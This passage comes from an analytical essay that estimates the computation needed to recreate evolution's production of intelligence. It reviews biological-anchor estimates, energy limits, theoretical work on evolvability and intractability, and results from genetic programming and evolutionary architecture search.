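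Shulman and Bostrom published a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. The top agrees with the table, but the bottom seems to be a thousand times too low. Their least demanding neuron model needs two or three orders of magnitude less than 1,000 FLOP/s, so at least 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives a low end of 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP/s. A low end of 10<sup>31</sup> would require a model that uses only one operation per neuron every thousand seconds.

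The correction strengthens their claim that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computer power, would not close the gap. At their rate of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century adds about 15 orders, raising the K computer's 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s to about 10<sup>31</sup>. By the published figure, that would roughly have been enough for the least demanding case. Reaching 10<sup>34</sup> would take 120 years, and reaching 10<sup>44</sup> nearly 190.

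The last column of the table gives the total computation, which is the rate multiplied by the 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds in a year. This is the figure to compare with later work, because it does not depend on how long the run takes.

### Counting worms

The same question came up eight years later in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same as human-level intelligence. She compared the task with several quantities from biology. The largest, which she called the evolution anchor, is the computation that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons.

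Her estimate has only two factors. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. For the computation going on at any moment she uses nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> of them are alive at a time, and the best-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she assumes 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. That makes

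10<sup>21</sup> worms × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

Including larger brains along with the worms' would not change the answer much. Cotra puts a human brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so the brains of today's seven billion people (her figure) perform about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10<sup>25</sup>. There were also no people for nearly all of the period.

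Her total is close to 3 × 10<sup>41</sup>, the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. This agreement is not strong evidence that either estimate is right, because it depends on choosing the neuron model that needs the least computation. Even their model of very simple individual neurons gives a total about 3,000 times hers.

Cotra treats the evolution anchor as a loose upper bound. She thinks it about 90% likely that this much computation, or less, would be enough to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even this much would not be enough, and she says that 25% would be defensible. She gives the anchor a weight of only about 10%, which is her probability that the requirement is near this amount and not lower.

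She expected a lower requirement mainly because of what AI systems had already done. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Evolution, at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, performed that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no cleverer than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. AlphaStar's skill is good evidence that gradient descent can produce some abilities with far less computation than evolution used, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to rerun evolution.

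Cotra also thought that people could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, but she left the anchor at 10<sup>41</sup>, partly because she might have missed some of the computation required. Cells signalled to one another before there were true neurons, and for animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

### The rest of the world

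Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra's figure of 10<sup>41</sup> counts only the computation done by the animals' neurons. A rerun of evolution also has to compute the world that the animals live in and react to, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network.

Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be, and he gave no total of his own. He considered possibilities ranging from the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, to a whole planet simulated as precisely as meteorologists now simulate the atmosphere. He noted that one supercomputer for weather and climate work already runs at 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s.

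Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated totals for such examples. Running the Minecraft hardware for a billion years would take about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and running an older atmospheric supercomputer for as long would take 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Both are negligible compared with the 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP for the brains. But these totals are for single copies of the software, and neither was built to hold 10<sup>21</sup> worms. If every worm had its own copy of Minecraft, the environment would take 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the brains.

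Simulating the environment could use as much computation as simulating the brains without changing the conclusion, because the total would only double. That would allow 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for the environment, or about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s for every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface, which is roughly what a modest graphics card can do. This would probably be enough to simulate a landscape in which large animals hunt and hide. Divided among the worms, however, it comes to only 10,000 FLOP/s each, and simulating soil chemistry in any detail would take far more. Whether Sempere's objection matters therefore depends on whether the small creatures need a realistic environment too.

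Shulman and Bostrom had already considered the objection that the simulated world must be realistic. They accept that a physically realistic world would take far more computation than a toy one, and that simulating it accurately down to the smallest particles would be infeasible. But they doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. AI programs often learn in very abstract settings, such as simple games or symbolic mathematics, and a setting built to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a realistic one.

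That reply is reasonable for a search that people design, but it is less useful to someone who wants to rerun blind evolution. A rerun is attractive because the process is known to have worked once, and Sempere says he found the anchor persuasive for this reason. Simplifying the world removes some of that assurance, because nobody knows which parts of it mattered.

At the other extreme, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose estimated the computation needed to simulate every atom. The estimate starts with 10<sup>10</sup> people of 10<sup>28</sup> atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover all other life and its surroundings, and assumes one operation per atom per second. Over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, this comes to 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt find the factor of a million arbitrary and one operation per atom far too few. They also doubt, reasonably, that every atom in every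 person mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

### A budget of sunlight

Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a limit that did not depend on counting animals. They built on Ege Erdil's idea of treating the Earth as a computer with a fixed supply of energy. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules from the Sun each year, and evolution cannot have performed more computation than that energy could power.

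Erdil converted joules into operations with Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy an ordinary computer must use to erase one bit of information. At that limit and at the temperature of outer space, Earth's whole energy budget could erase about 10<sup>47</sup> bits a year. Erdil then roughly adjusted this figure down for several reasons. Earth is a hundred times warmer than space, which raises the minimum energy per erasure by the same factor. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real organisms use far more energy than the limit requires, and most sunlight never goes into evolution. He arrived at 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP a year, or 10<sup>45</sup> over a billion years.

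Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human being. They divided the energy in a person's daily food by the number of operations the brain performs in a day, then calculated how much computation a billion years of sunlight would allow at that energy per operation. They reasoned that an average joule of sunlight surely produces less computation than a joule of human food, since much of the light is reflected or only warms the air. This gave an upper bound of about 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, or 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> using the energy of the brain alone. With the whole body, their best guess was 1.8 × 10<sup>37</sup> and their lower bound 1.8 × 10<sup>35</sup>.

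The arithmetic behind these bounds is hard to reproduce, which weakens their apparent independent support for Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup>. A person runs on about 100 watts. If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, as Cotra assumes, that is 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule of food. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> joules, so the bound should be about 4 × 10<sup>46</sup>, about two million times higher than the published one. Excluding the sunlight that is reflected or absorbed in the atmosphere, which Ahuja and Schmidt put at about half, would only halve this. The published bound must include other large reductions, or a much lower figure for the brain, and is only as reliable as those. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that published estimates for the brain range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, and the bound changes in proportion to the estimate used.

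They also acknowledge that they wrote the draft part-time over two months in a mentorship programme, and they call the conversion from energy to FLOP "very weird". They recognise that a computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used. If so, an upper limit on how much evolution computed would not limit the resources needed to copy it.

The estimates so far, as totals:

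| Estimate | What it counts | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bound | Sunlight, at the efficiency of the human body | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Cotra | Nervous systems, with worms as the typical animal | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected low end | 10<sup>25</sup> neurons, cheapest model | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Erdil | Sunlight, with deductions from Landauer's limit | 10<sup>45</sup> |
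| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 10<sup>25</sup> neurons, most detailed model | 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |
| Meandering Moose | Every atom of living things and their surroundings | 10<sup>60</sup> |

All of these estimates are for evolution on one planet. If Earth was lucky, the search might have to run many times. Erdil used Hanson's model of hard steps to estimate the correction and concluded it was probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10<sup>47</sup>. He also suggested that no correction might be needed because the abilities that matter all appeared in the last 10 million years, which is probably too short a time to contain a hard step. Under Hard Intelligence, a correction of this size would be too small.

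### Twenty years at the present pace

Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run with a published estimate of its computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, puts it at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited that estimate in September 2025. Developers often keep such figures secret, so a newer model may have used more. At Cotra's rate for evolution, Grok 4's training corresponds to 50 seconds of animal life.

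The gap between 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>41</sup> is a factor of 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>. That sounds insurmountable, but the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace the gap closes in

log(2 × 10<sup>14</sup>) / log 5 ≈ 20 years.

At four- to sixfold growth per year, Epoch AI's range of uncertainty, it would take between 18 and 24 years. Even Erdil's estimate of 10<sup>45</sup> would take only about 26 years at fivefold growth. Exponential growth makes the disagreements between the estimates look almost unimportant, since another factor of a thousand adds little more than four years.

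The growth is unlikely to last that long. The computation used in training runs has grown faster than the supply of chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026). A few developers can outpace the market for a while by buying a larger share of the chips, but Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend more directly on total production. Training runs have also been lasting longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that this lengthening could stop around 2027. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the gap would take 36 years to close.

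### What the electricity would come to

Energy is a harder limit. Epoch AI describes a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. That is roughly 1,600 watts per H100, including cooling and other equipment. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in the arithmetic commonly used for training, so each joule buys about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. At that efficiency,

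10<sup>41</sup> FLOP / (6 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per joule) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> joules.

The world uses about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules of energy a year from all sources. One rerun of evolution would therefore take more than 250 million times the world's yearly energy use, or all the sunlight that reaches Earth in 40,000 years. The actual energy use would be even higher, because real training runs never keep their chips fully busy. Even Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess, which is several thousand times lower than Cotra's, would need nearly 50,000 years of the world's energy.

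The twenty-year extrapolation leaves all this out. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that hardware became about 12 times as energy-efficient in ten years, while training computation that grows fivefold a year increases about ten million times over the same period. If both trends continued from Grok 4, a single training run ten years later would use as much energy as the whole world does now. Repeating evolution would still take 20 million times as much computation as that run.

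Developers have also saved energy by calculating with less precise numbers, which Epoch AI counts as a further eightfold gain. They are unlikely to repeat that gain every decade, because the numbers are already short. Even if they did, rerunning evolution twenty years from now would still need almost 30,000 times the world's present yearly energy use.

Even perfect hardware would not be enough. At room temperature, Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules per bit erased. If each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, as Erdil assumed, a computer working at the limit would still need 50 to 500 years of the world's energy use to perform 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory go below this limit, but nobody has built one that could do such work. On any ordinary computer, the search would have to use far fewer operations than evolution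 did.

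## How much cheaper could a designed search be?

Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence, so much of evolution's computation went to other things. An engineer could hope to skip that part. Nobody knows how much computation this would save, because that depends on whether small improvements lead all the way to human-level intelligence and whether a test can detect them.

### What an engineer could leave out

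Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which natural evolution was an inefficient search for intelligence. Survival and reproduction depend on many other traits, and much of natural selection goes into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Intelligence can also require more energy and a slower childhood, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it can use what it has learned. A mutation that improves learning may therefore spread slowly, which delays every later mutation that builds on it. A computer search could select for intelligence alone, although a slow childhood would still require extra computation.

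In nature, the same lethal mutations also recur generation after generation, and natural selection makes no use of the fact that some mutations have similar effects. A program could record which changes fail and stop making them. Evolution can get stuck at a local optimum too, as Hillis's sorting programs did. An engineer could notice this and increase the variation, or supply a series of progressively harder tests.

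Some of these savings are smaller than they look. Preventing the death of an embryo that hasn't yet grown a brain saves almost nothing, because the usual estimates count the neurons of living animals. Shorter trials could save more. Shulman and Bostrom think a test could measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime. If five minutes of testing replaced a year of life, the computation per animal would fall by a factor of about 100,000. But five minutes is too short to test whether an animal can learn over months.

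Shulman and Bostrom do not try to add the savings up. For all anyone knows, they write, the total could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's estimate of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, that range runs from hopeless to trivial:

| Saving | FLOP left | Compared with Grok 4's training | What it would take at present efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10<sup>36</sup> | 2 billion times as much | 2,800 years of the world's energy use |
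| 10 orders of magnitude | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20,000 times as much | 10 days of the world's energy use |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10<sup>16</sup> | One 50-billionth as much | 10 seconds on one H100 chip |

The last row is hard to believe, since somebody would probably have stumbled on a search that needs so little compute already. If the right starting point is the most detailed neuron model, at 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP, even the largest saving leaves a search that needs about as much compute as Grok 4's training run.

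### A hundred bits, scored in different ways

The saving depends above all on the fitness landscape, the imaginary terrain in which the height of the ground stands for the score. A string of 100 bits shows how much difference the landscape makes. Suppose first that every correct bit raises the score, as in OneMax. The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps a single string, copies it, flips each bit of the copy with a probability of 1/100, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. When k bits are wrong, the chance that one trial corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is

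k × (1/100) × (99/100)<sup>99</sup> ≈ k/270.

With 50 bits wrong, this happens about once in five trials, and with one bit wrong, once in 270. Adding up the waiting times gives roughly e·n·ln n trials for a string of n bits, where e is about 2.718. For 100 bits, that is about 1,250 trials.

If the test is changed so that only the perfect string scores and every other string gets zero, selection can't favor any string over another until the search hits the answer by luck. That takes about 2<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, trials, which would last 40 trillion years at a billion trials a second. The strings and mutations are the same as before, so the change of test alone increases the number of trials by 27 orders of magnitude.

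Most real problems probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose the score rises only when a whole block of bits is right, and the search guesses one block at a time. With blocks of ten bits it needs about 10,000 trials, with blocks of twenty about 5 million, and with blocks of fifty about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The number of trials depends mostly on the largest improvement the search has to make in a single step.

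In principle, a generous test could therefore shorten the search by 25 orders of magnitude. But to write such a test for these strings, the designer must already know which bits are correct, and nobody knows the equivalent for intelligence. Even if evolution had a smooth path from the first nervous systems to human brains, that path depended on nature's tests and materials, and a designer who changes them may remove it.

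### Evolution as a restricted way of learning

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked in *Evolvability* (2009) which landscapes evolution can climb in a reasonable time. He treats an organism as a rule that turns conditions into responses, and supposes an ideal rule that gives the best response to every combination of conditions. The organism's performance is its average agreement with the ideal rule over the conditions it meets. In each generation it produces a limited number of mutants. Selection picks one that performs measurably better or, if none does, one that performs about as well.

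A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process comes close to perfect performance whichever rule in the class is the target. The numbers of generations, mutants and experiences may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Valiant proved that every evolvable class is also learnable from examples, but that some learnable classes are not evolvable. A learner can examine each example separately, while evolution gets only an average score.

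A designed search can solve parity problems far more easily than evolution can. Suppose there are 100 conditions, each equally likely to hold or not, and the right response depends on whether an odd or even number of them hold within some secret subset. An organism that has the subset wrong by a single condition will respond correctly half the time, no better than guessing, so the fitness landscape is flat except for one peak, as with the all-or-nothing string. But a learner that records slightly more than 100 examples of the conditions and the right response can usually work out the subset by algebra.

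Some simple rules, such as "respond only if all of these conditions hold", are evolvable under the same assumption about the conditions. Nobody has shown whether the rules behind human thought are more like these or more like parity. Valiant's definition also requires success on every target in a class, whereas natural evolution needed to find only one kind of mind. The theory does establish that a designer who uses individual errors as well as total scores can solve problems that selection cannot.

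### A billion weights at once

Gradient descent uses such errors to work out how to change each weight, and its advantage over random mutation grows with the size of the network. In a network with n weights, a random direction typically has only about 1/√n of its length along the gradient. With a billion weights, a small random step therefore changes the score only about 1/32,000 as much as an equally long step along the gradient, and half the time it makes the score worse. Evolution strategies average many noisy copies to find a better direction, but N copies raise the fraction only to about √(N/n). In the billion-weight network, thirty copies would raise it to about 1/6,000, and recovering most of the gradient would take about as many copies as there are weights.

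By this reasoning, the experiment in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) should have failed. Qiu, Gan and colleagues adjusted every weight of seven language models, each with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, using just 30 noisy copies per step. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies on networks with at most a few million weights. The models had to solve Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

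Evolution strategies beat both of the standard methods they tried on all seven models. Accuracy in per cent for three of them was:

| Model | Before tuning | Best result of the standard methods | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |

Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolutionary run but tuned the settings of the standard methods for each model, so the comparison does not obviously favour evolution.

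The standard methods were forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and gradient descent makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Like evolution, reinforcement learning starts from one score per answer, and it is hard to tell which words were responsible for the score. The gradient method that evolution beat therefore had almost as little information as evolution did. Gradient descent has far more information when the training data supply the correct next word at every point. That helps to explain why Sarkar and colleagues' language model, which was evolved from scratch, took so much more processor time than the one trained by gradient descent.

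A likely reason 30 copies were enough is that gradient descent had already trained the models on huge amounts of text. After that training, many small changes could improve their arithmetic, and only a few independent directions may have mattered, so the effective n would have been far below a billion. The forgetting that researchers reported in 2026 would fit this explanation, since a score for one task doesn't stop the model's other abilities from drifting. A search that evolved intelligence from nothing would start without that training. Gradient descent could still do the learning within each candidate's lifetime, leaving evolution to make the choices that have no gradient, such as how to connect the network.

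### When the test misleads the search

The obvious fitness function for intelligence is an intelligence test. Every early candidate would score zero on a hard one, just as almost every string did on the all-or-nothing test. Easier tests help only if the designs that pass them are also good starting points for passing harder ones. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two researchers in evolutionary computation, used robots in mazes to show that this condition can fail. If robots are scored on how close they get to the exit, those that enter a dead end beside it do well, while those that start along the real route score badly because it first leads away. Such a score is called deceptive. A test of abstract reasoning could be deceptive too, if general intelligence has to develop from abilities that look nothing like reasoning.

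Lehman and Stanley therefore proposed searching without a fixed objective. They first rewarded behaviour for being new, whether or not it brought the robot closer to the exit. Stanley developed the broader idea of open-ended search at a Santa Fe Institute workshop in July 2021, which Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) summarise in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*. He argued that much of natural evolution's success comes from continually producing more complex and diverse organisms. But natural evolution does not directly reward novelty, so he looked for conditions under which novelty appears without such a reward.

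One condition is an environment that evolves along with its inhabitants. Stanley illustrated this with a population of mazes that evolved alongside a population of maze-solvers. A solver could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one solver solved it. This minimal criterion replaced competition for the best score. Stanley also limited how many solvers could reproduce by solving the same maze, so that they could not all rely on the easiest one.

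People at the workshop doubted that this would be enough. One thought that diversity should appear by itself and that having to enforce it was a sign of failure. Another expected the process to eventually converge or stop producing anything new. Stanley himself conceded that even an evolving maze is far less rich than natural environments. Millhouse and colleagues also cite a list by Risto Miikkulainen and Stephanie Forrest of areas where evolutionary computation lags behind biology, including open-endedness, major changes of design, and the complicated way genes give rise to bodies. Researchers do not yet know which features of biology produce these advantages.

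Open-ended search also conflicts with the savings in computation that Shulman and Bostrom hope for. They count the race between parasites and immune systems as waste, but Stanley regards races between adversaries as one of the sources of new designs. Traits that have nothing to do with intelligence may also have been steps towards it. Selecting only for intelligence would reduce the computation needed for each generation, but it might also remove those steps. Keeping all of nature's variety would avoid that risk but lose the savings. We would need to know in much more detail how intelligence evolved to tell which parts were waste.

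Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, extend the case beyond evolution. They argue that a system can learn from a fixed dataset or simulator only what its makers put in. Their example is a digital assistant that becomes outdated as new products and events appear. They want a learner that keeps looking for tasks at the edge of its ability, because it learns nothing from tasks it has mastered and little from tasks far beyond it. They claim that general intelligence arises "if and only if" such exploration continues. This follows partly from their definition of general intelligence as a system that keeps becoming more general. Under that definition, a machine that matched people at every kind of mental work and then stopped improving would not count as generally intelligent.

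### Clune's AI-generating algorithm

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, turns these ideas into a plan for general AI in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019). He contrasts it with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and then combine them. He lists dozens of components that might be necessary, from attention and memory to curiosity, and says the list is far from complete. Each has many variants that affect one another, so he thinks combining them could take an effort like the Apollo programme.

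An "AI-generating algorithm" would find the components itself. It has three parts:

1. It searches for the architecture, meaning the kinds of units in a network and how they connect.
2. It searches for the learning algorithm, the rule by which the network changes with experience. People now choose this rule, and usually choose a form of gradient descent.
3. It generates the environments in which the networks learn, and makes them harder or different as the networks improve.

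None of the three parts requires evolution, and researchers can use gradient descent for some of the work. They had studied the first two parts for decades but had done very little on the third, which Clune considers the hardest. The third part replaces the fixed fitness function with a supply of new problems, so it has the same difficulty that Stanley faced with mazes. Someone still has to define the space of possible environments and decide which ones are worth keeping.

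Clune gives two main reasons for optimism. The first is that machine learning has a history of learned solutions replacing hand-made ones. In computer vision, researchers first wrote the rules by hand, then designed features for a program to combine, and from about 2012 let networks learn the whole task. The second is that Darwinian evolution has already produced the human mind, so he calls his route the only one "that we are certain can work". But evolution had a whole planet and possibly a great deal of luck, and no simplified version of it has yet produced a human-level mind, so the certainty doesn't extend to a simplified version. Clune acknowledges that natural evolution took "unfathomable" computation and that how to abstract the parts that mattered is an open question. He thought his route was more likely than not to reach general AI before the manual one, but with high uncertainty.

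The computation the plan needs depends on how many candidates it must try, because testing each architecture or learning rule requires training a network with it. If each trial took as much computation as training Grok 4 and the search needed 10,000 trials, the total would be 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, one 20-billionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. Trials with smaller networks would take less computation, but they would help only if what works in a small network also works in a large one. The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration, and nothing in the plan limits how many trials the search might need.

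### A disputed proof of impossibility

No saving would help if every feasible search were bound to fail, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved something close to this. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and has ideal conditions. She can collect perfect records of situations and of how people behave in them, and she can use any method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, of limited length, that satisfies

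Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains those that a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour would pass as human. Dr. Ingenia has to beat that chance by only a small margin ε(n), and her method is allowed to fail most of the time.

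Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable, meaning that the resources required become astronomical as situations grow more complex. The proof relies on a standard but unproven assumption of computer science. It starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which another researcher had already proved intractable. One receives labelled bit strings and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and must tell which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, one could give it these labelled strings in place of human behaviour and test the program it produced. Good predictions would mean that the first case holds, and bad ones the second. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so it cannot exist.

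Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof substitutes the puzzle's examples for human behaviour, and a method might work on human behaviour but fail on those examples. The proof needs a method that can learn from almost any source of data, including sources that scramble their output like a secret code. Human behaviour has much more structure than that, since records of people playing chess, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

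Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would lead to false conclusions about other tasks. Its mathematics isn't specific to people, so one could replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that no machine can feasibly learn to label them. Neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The proof could also be used to "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The networks succeeded because their design suited natural images, and Guerzhoy argues that a proof about human-like AI would have to rule out any design similarly suited to human behaviour.

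He also considers repairing the argument by noting that people can follow algorithms, so some of their behaviour may be as hard to learn as a secret code. But people have small working memories and usually carry out long procedures on paper. Learning may become much easier if the records include the intermediate steps, and without them the problem may be hard only because useful data was withheld.

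Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every source of data, but it leaves open how hard human behaviour is to learn. Computer scientists already knew this general limit in outline. Guerzhoy does not claim that building human-like AI is tractable.

Dr. Ingenia may use any method, so the theorem would cover an evolutionary search that scored candidates by how closely they resembled recorded human behaviour, and the same objection would apply. It does not cover a search that scores candidates by survival or by solving puzzles, because such a search never samples human behaviour. Natural evolution selected for survival and produced human minds. That alone does not prove the problem tractable, since evolution may have succeeded on Earth by luck.

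Two related papers apply similar mathematics to evolution directly. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) examines three theories of how people act sensibly without impossible amounts of calculation. One of them holds that the mind relies on a toolbox of simple rules, each suited to certain situations. All three rely on evolution to find a mind that works quickly, and the paper proves that finding one is intractable under each theory. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* reports that the difficulty remains for the toolbox theory even if the rules evolved together with the environment.

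These results suggest that evolution may not find a good design even when the design is simple to run. But they too concern general problems, in which a method must cope with every environment that fits the description. Evolution only had to adapt our ancestors to one planet's history, and we don't know how hard that particular case was. Rich and colleagues accept that researchers rarely know exactly how evolution proceeded, and they present their result as a gap in the three theories' explanations.

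## What has artificial evolution produced so far?

Theory doesn't settle how hard it is to evolve intelligence, so this section looks at what people have evolved so far. Since about 1990, researchers have evolved computer programs, neural networks, populations of self-copying code, electronic circuits and an antenna that flew in space. Several of these designs matched or beat the work of human experts. All the evolved systems are small, though, and when researchers kept a search running, it usually stopped producing anything more complex.

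### Koza's genetic programming

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, developed genetic programming in the 1990s as a way to evolve programs. He wrote each program as a tree. In the formula (x × x) + 3, the plus sign is the trunk, with x × x as one branch and 3 as the other. Recombination swaps a branch of one parent for a branch of another. Suppose the score measures how well a formula fits data generated by x² + x + 1, and the parents are (x × x) + 3 and (x + 1) × 5. Swapping the 3 with the (x + 1) produces the children (x × x) + (x + 1), which fits perfectly, and 3 × 5, which always gives 15 and will probably leave no descendants.

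By 2010 Koza had counted at least 76 results from genetic programming that he considered competitive with human work, including electrical circuits, lenses and game strategies. Some reproduced inventions that people had already patented. His group's runs typically lasted 3.4 days. The longest took 28.8 days on a machine with 1,000 nodes. It produced two inventions that he judged patentable, both concerning controllers that keep industrial machinery steady.

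In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that most of the improvement came from using more computing power to search more of the possible designs, much as random guessing would. He also cites a 2009 review by Woodward and Bai, which found that few papers on genetic programming tried to evolve programs that can repeat steps and use memory. The programs that did evolve had at most two nested loops, meaning one repetition inside another.

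Koza's list doesn't show whether evolution did better than random search would have. Testing that requires running both on the same problem with the same number of trials.

### Evolved networks against random ones

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues at Google made this comparison using neural networks that label photographs (*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, 2018). Each candidate was a network architecture. The computer trained it briefly by gradient descent, then scored it by its accuracy on pictures held back from training.

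The population held 100 architectures. In each cycle the computer drew 25 at random, copied the best of them, usually made one small random change to the copy, then trained it and added it to the population. It then removed the oldest architecture, however well it had scored. A network can score well by luck in a single training run, but under this rule its design lasts only if its descendants also score well in their own training runs.

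Each run used 450 graphics processors for about seven days and tried 20,000 architectures. Over five runs of each method, evolution found more accurate networks than random search did. It also improved faster than reinforcement learning, the leading method at the time, though both reached the same accuracy by the end. An enlarged version of the best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, correctly labelled 83.9% of the test photographs in ImageNet on its first guess. This was a record, and Real and colleagues say that no previous evolved image classifier had beaten hand-designed ones.

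However, people had done most of the design. Every candidate was a stack of copies of two modules, and evolution only arranged five pairs of operations inside each module. The operations came from a short list that experts already knew to be useful. People also set the size of the final network, and gradient descent found its weights.

Random search can do surprisingly well in a space like that. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tried random architectures but stopped training the weak ones early, which left more time for the others. Their best network misclassified 2.85% of a standard set of small pictures, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method based on reinforcement learning. The best methods still did better than random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar did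 not test the evolutionary method behind AmoebaNet, so its advantage over random search stands. But their result suggests that much of the success of architecture search came from the experts who chose the building blocks. They also examined 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences and found that none could be reproduced exactly.

### Learning algorithms from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of the expert-designed building blocks. Each candidate was a program in three parts. The first set up a small memory, the second made a prediction, and the third changed the memory after receiving the right answer. Evolution assembled all three from a list of 65 mathematical operations, chosen because people typically learn them by the end of high school. The list included addition, multiplication and sines, but no derivatives and nothing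 specific to machine learning.

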